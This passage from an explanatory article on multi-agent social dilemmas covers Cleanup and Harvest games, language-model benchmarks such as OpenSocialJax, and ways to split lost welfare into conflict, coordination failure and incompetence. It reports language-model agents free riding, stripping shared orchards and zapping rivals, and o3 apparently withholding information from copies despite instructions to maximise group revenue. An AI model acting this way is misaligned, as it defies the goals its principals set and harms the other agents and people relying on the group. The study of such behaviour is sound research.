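| 5 | 300 | 60 | – |

If two others are already cleaning, an agent gets 50 apples by staying in the orchard and 40 by joining them, so it stays. If only one other is cleaning, joining raises the agent's harvest from 20 to 25. Selfish agents would therefore settle on two cleaners and 200 apples in total. If all five cleaned, each would do better, with 60 apples, but any one of them could then get 100 by stopping.

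The number of cleaners needed also matters. In Guo and colleagues' version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. One or two agents gain nothing by cleaning, so a group in which nobody cleans can stay that way even if every member is willing to do its share. This may partly explain why their selfish agents had a return of 0.

### Language models at the river

*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, tests language models in versions of both games whose rules the models have to discover. Five copies of one model play together. They can't communicate or see each other's scores, and each agent is told in its prompt that only the apples it eats itself count. In OpenCleanup, agents make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in the right order, and only seven of the 16 possible pairs work. In OpenHarvest, hidden rules determine what an apple of each colour and ripeness is worth and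 how fast it regrows. The rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, and each agent carries a short list of lessons from one trial to the next. Each model played three such series of each game.

These are the average returns per agent in OpenHarvest. The last column divides the return by the points per apple.

| Model | Return | Points per apple | Apples eaten (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
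| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

Claude's return was 63% higher than Gemma's, but Claude ate only about 18% more apples. Most of its lead came from eating apples when they were worth most. That looks like skill, although an agent may also pick an unripe apple because a rival would otherwise take it.

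In OpenCleanup, GPT-6-Sol's returns were distributed as evenly as Claude's, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but were much lower. The models with the lowest returns also had the most unequal distributions. In OpenHarvest, the seven models other than Claude had similar Gini coefficients, close to that of a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can.

The teams drifted towards free riding. The study measures how widely a team shares the cleaning using the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the work. If five agents do 40%, 40%, 20%, 0% and 0% of the cleaning, the effective number is about 2.8. This number fell over the five trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was slow to master the tools.

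Fewer cleaners can also mean a sensible division of labour, so the study checked how much cleaning the teams did in total. Claude and Gemma kept cleaning nearly as much, and their returns stayed about the same or rose. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less. After one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, while a teammate noted that it had cleared 49 patches of waste and eaten nothing.

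Lack of skill is an unlikely cause of this decline, because agents learned nearly all their recipes in the first two trials and their prompts kept a record of them. But incompetence probably explains most of the loss in Qwen3.5-4B's first trial. Its teams first cleared waste at step 324 of 400 and ate their first apple at step 390, compared with steps 21 and 157 for Claude.

Every OpenHarvest team eventually stripped its orchard, but Claude's teams kept theirs going much longer than the other teams did, and longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would strip the patches anyway.

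The study also placed one Claude agent among four other models. In OpenCleanup, Claude did most of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Collective return was therefore high and no agent attacked another, even though one agent was working largely for the others' benefit. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped showing restraint and its return fell to the others' level. It still picked apples at their most valuable stage, which suggests that its skill at timing did not depend on its partners.

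Agents cannot attack each other in OpenCleanup, because the beam acts only on waste. In OpenHarvest, a zap sends its target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. In one sample prompt, two rivals had zapped a GPT-6-Sol agent three times within the first 40 steps. A Claude agent noted that zapping the main overharvester once or twice had not stopped it. The study does not report the total number of zaps, so only the OpenCleanup losses are certain to have happened without attacks.

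### What a low return can mean

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes direct defection, free riding, coordination failure and delayed collective harm. All of these can lower a group's return, and so can incompetence. This makes it hard to measure conflict by lost welfare, because the same total can result from any of these causes. Gallego's study had a similar difficulty with too few and too many cleaners.

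Some of Melting Pot's background players show how coordination can fail even among agents willing to cooperate. In Clean Up, these players start cleaning only when at least two others are cleaning, and a more suspicious kind requires at least three. A group of only these players would never start cleaning, though they would all continue once enough of them had begun.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed opposed incentives. Ten copies of a language model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other copies held. Agents lost nothing by passing on a piece, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Perfect play completes about 204 tasks, but OpenAI's o3, one of eight models from 2025, completed only 17% of that number.

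To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, reaching 26% when software answered and 86% when software made the requests.

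The separation is less clear for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, even though it had answered about 95% of the requests from its own copies. The constant automatic requests may have changed the model's behavior, in which case the test did not isolate its willingness to help.

### Changing the agents' goals

Another way to test whether opposed incentives cause a loss is to remove them by training agents on shared reward, then see whether the group does better. Agapiou and colleagues' agents did worse overall when trained this way but better in Clean Up. Agents trained on shared reward also did best in two versions of Commons Harvest and in the grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

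If agents trained on a shared reward harvest more than selfish ones, selfish incentives probably reduce the group's harvest by at least the difference. A smaller harvest is less informative, because selfish incentives may still reduce the harvest even though the shared reward made learning harder by more than it helped.

The size of the improvement depends on the training method. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, fully shared reward gave a return of 970 and partly shared reward gave as much as 1,780. Another method penalises agents when the balance between their own and others' rewards departs from a target, and it gave 1,410 with the most altruistic target. Since selfish agents got nothing, any of these figures could serve as the estimate of how much return the group lost through selfishness.

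*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how strongly a game's incentives oppose cooperation. Agents exchange a fixed part of their rewards, and the experimenters increase that part until the agents' policies change from selfish to cooperative. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still resolving the dilemma. For two-player Coins, Guo and colleagues' results suggest a level between two thirds and four fifths. Pairs had a return of 162 when each agent kept two thirds, close to their best of 164, but only 93 when each kept four fifths. If a group still does badly after sharing more than the game requires, it must have a problem other than the dilemma.

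Researchers can also change how a group organises itself without changing the payoffs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that harvested a common stock and could not attack. In each cycle, the agents privately decided how much to take, and what remained grew by a random factor of up to three. In some groups, candidates proposed harvesting policies and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. Elected leadership raised social welfare by 55% and survival time by 129%.

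The agents didn't have to follow the winning policy, so part of the loss without leaders probably came from the lack of an agreed plan. But the candidates also harvested, and they had assigned personalities, some of them altruistic, so the groups differed in their goals as well as their organisation.

### Measuring alignment and capability separately

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study agents that act on behalf of people, and define separate measures of what agents want and what they can do. If the people are left out, three measures remain:

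- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to the others, from 0 for its worst possible response to 1 for its best. In the example above, an agent facing two cleaners can get 40 or 50 apples. If it chooses at random and averages 45, its capability is 0.5.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are, with 1 meaning identical.
- Collective capability is how far the agents overcome their selfish incentives, whether through promises, norms or anything else.

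Let W be the group's welfare, W* the highest possible welfare and W_0 the welfare in the worst equilibrium. W_ε is the lowest welfare that could result if the agents make mistakes as large as the ones they actually make. Collective capability δ is then defined by W = W_ε + δ(W* − W_0). Rearranging this splits the loss in two:

W* − W = (W_0 − W_ε) + (1 − δ)(W* − W_0)

Suppose the five Cleanup agents collect 150 apples, when the maximum is 300 and the equilibrium with two cleaners gives 200. If individual mistakes could lower the equilibrium total from 200 to 130, then δ is 0.2. Of the 150 apples lost, 70 are due to those mistakes and 80 to incentives the agents failed to overcome. The loss of 80 is closer to conflict, since it fits Clifton's explanation that agents end up in conflict when they can't make binding promises.

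Collective alignment limits how well the group can do. In the example, each agent does best when it is the only one who doesn't clean, which gets it 100 apples. Those five best results add up to 500, but the agents can't all get them at once, and the most they can collect together is 300. The gap comes from their opposed preferences, and they can't avoid it.

These measures are hard to apply to real agents. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from data much more accurately than capability. If agents always play the same way, the data don't show what would have happened had they played better or worse, and data from group play alone don't show how each agent would do by itself. The proposed estimates therefore require observing the agents both alone and together. The commons experiment made a rough version of this comparison. An agent trained alone on a small map learned restraint,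 but twelve together did not, which suggests the collapse was not simply a failure to learn how apples grow.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) look for opposed incentives in the learning process. An agent learns by adjusting the numbers in its neural network, and a gradient is the direction of adjustment that raises some quantity fastest. Each agent calculates one gradient for its own expected return and another for the group's average. The two conflict if their dot product is negative, which means a small step along the agent's own gradient would lower the group's average return.

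In the Cleanup example, an agent that starts to clean when two others are already cleaning loses apples while the group gains, so the gradients conflict. The gradients don't conflict when only one other agent is cleaning, because the agent and the group both gain.

If the gradients conflict, the method follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. Kim and Sycara tested it in a four-agent Cleanup where two agents start near the river and two near the orchard. Agents trained only on their own reward failed to learn. When agents were trained on the group's reward, one took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. The new method had a similar average return but lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.56 to 0.22.

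These results cover returns and fairness, not how often the gradients conflicted, so they don't show how much of the loss came from opposed incentives. The test also covers only small changes from current behaviour. If apples grow only when at least three agents clean, and nobody is cleaning, one agent starting to clean changes nobody's return. The test would detect no conflict, even though the group gets no apples and each agent would be tempted to free-ride once enough others were cleaning.

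### Is depletion harm by other means?

Attack counts also have a problem, because a group can ruin its commons without any attacks and still score as peaceful. One reply is that overharvesting and free riding also harm others, so the count should include them.

How much harm a free-rider does again depends on whether the alternative is that it is absent or that it cleans. When two of the five agents clean, removing one non-cleaner would give the remaining four 50 more apples in total, while having it clean would give them 90 more.

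But the free-rider gains 10 apples by not cleaning and gives up nothing to cause this loss, so this is not costly harm. It also doesn't fit Skaperdas and Vaidya's definition, which requires inputs that work against one another, because a free-rider only withholds its contribution to production. Stripping a patch before rivals can reach it comes closer to that definition, because agents then spend effort getting there first.

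A measure of harm could count an act only if the others lose more from it than the agent gains. Counting every loss to others would be too broad, because any apple that one agent eats is an apple the others can't have. Under the narrower rule, taking the last apple in a patch would often count as harm, since it ends all regrowth there, but picking from a thick patch usually wouldn't. Free riding in the example would count if agents are expected to clean, because the others lose 90 apples and the free-rider gains 10.

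### Dividing a loss among its causes

Researchers could measure how much of a loss is due to conflict by changing the agents' goals and their coordination separately while holding their skill fixed. Language models make this practical because a prompt can change a model's goal without retraining it. *OpenSocialJax* did part of this with GPT-6-Luna. It used prompts that were identical except that they told some agents (cooperators) to care about the group's total and others (defectors) to care only about their own score. Groups of five cooperators earned more than groups of five defectors in both games. The same model played both roles, so its basic abilities can't explain the difference.

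The experiment would also need to give some groups a shared plan, such as a rota for cleaning, and to give all agents the tool recipes in advance. Suppose the best possible total is 300 apples and the groups collect these amounts:

| Goal in the prompt | No plan | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 120 | 200 |
| Group total | 230 | 270 |

Agents that care about the group and have a plan still fall 30 apples short, probably because they lack skill. The selfish agents could have collected the other 150 with the abilities they have. Changing the goal adds 110 apples without a plan but only 70 with one, so there is no single correct way to divide the 150 between opposed goals and poor coordination. Averaging over both orders of changing the goal and adding the plan attributes 90 to opposed goals and 60 to poor coordination.

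The whole loss of 150 could count as a loss from conflict under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition, provided the agents could have shared the extra apples so that nobody was worse off. A narrower definition that requires opposed incentives would count about 90.

Reinforcement learners are harder to test because a new reward requires new training, which also changes their skill. Agapiou and colleagues built some of their background players from a network trained to carry out goals on command and a short program that chose the goals. To limit the change in skill, researchers could keep such a network fixed and train only the part that decides when to clean and when to eat, once on selfish reward and once on shared reward. Both groups would then be equally good at cleaning and eating. Repeating the runs with the beam switched off would show how much of the loss depended on attacks.
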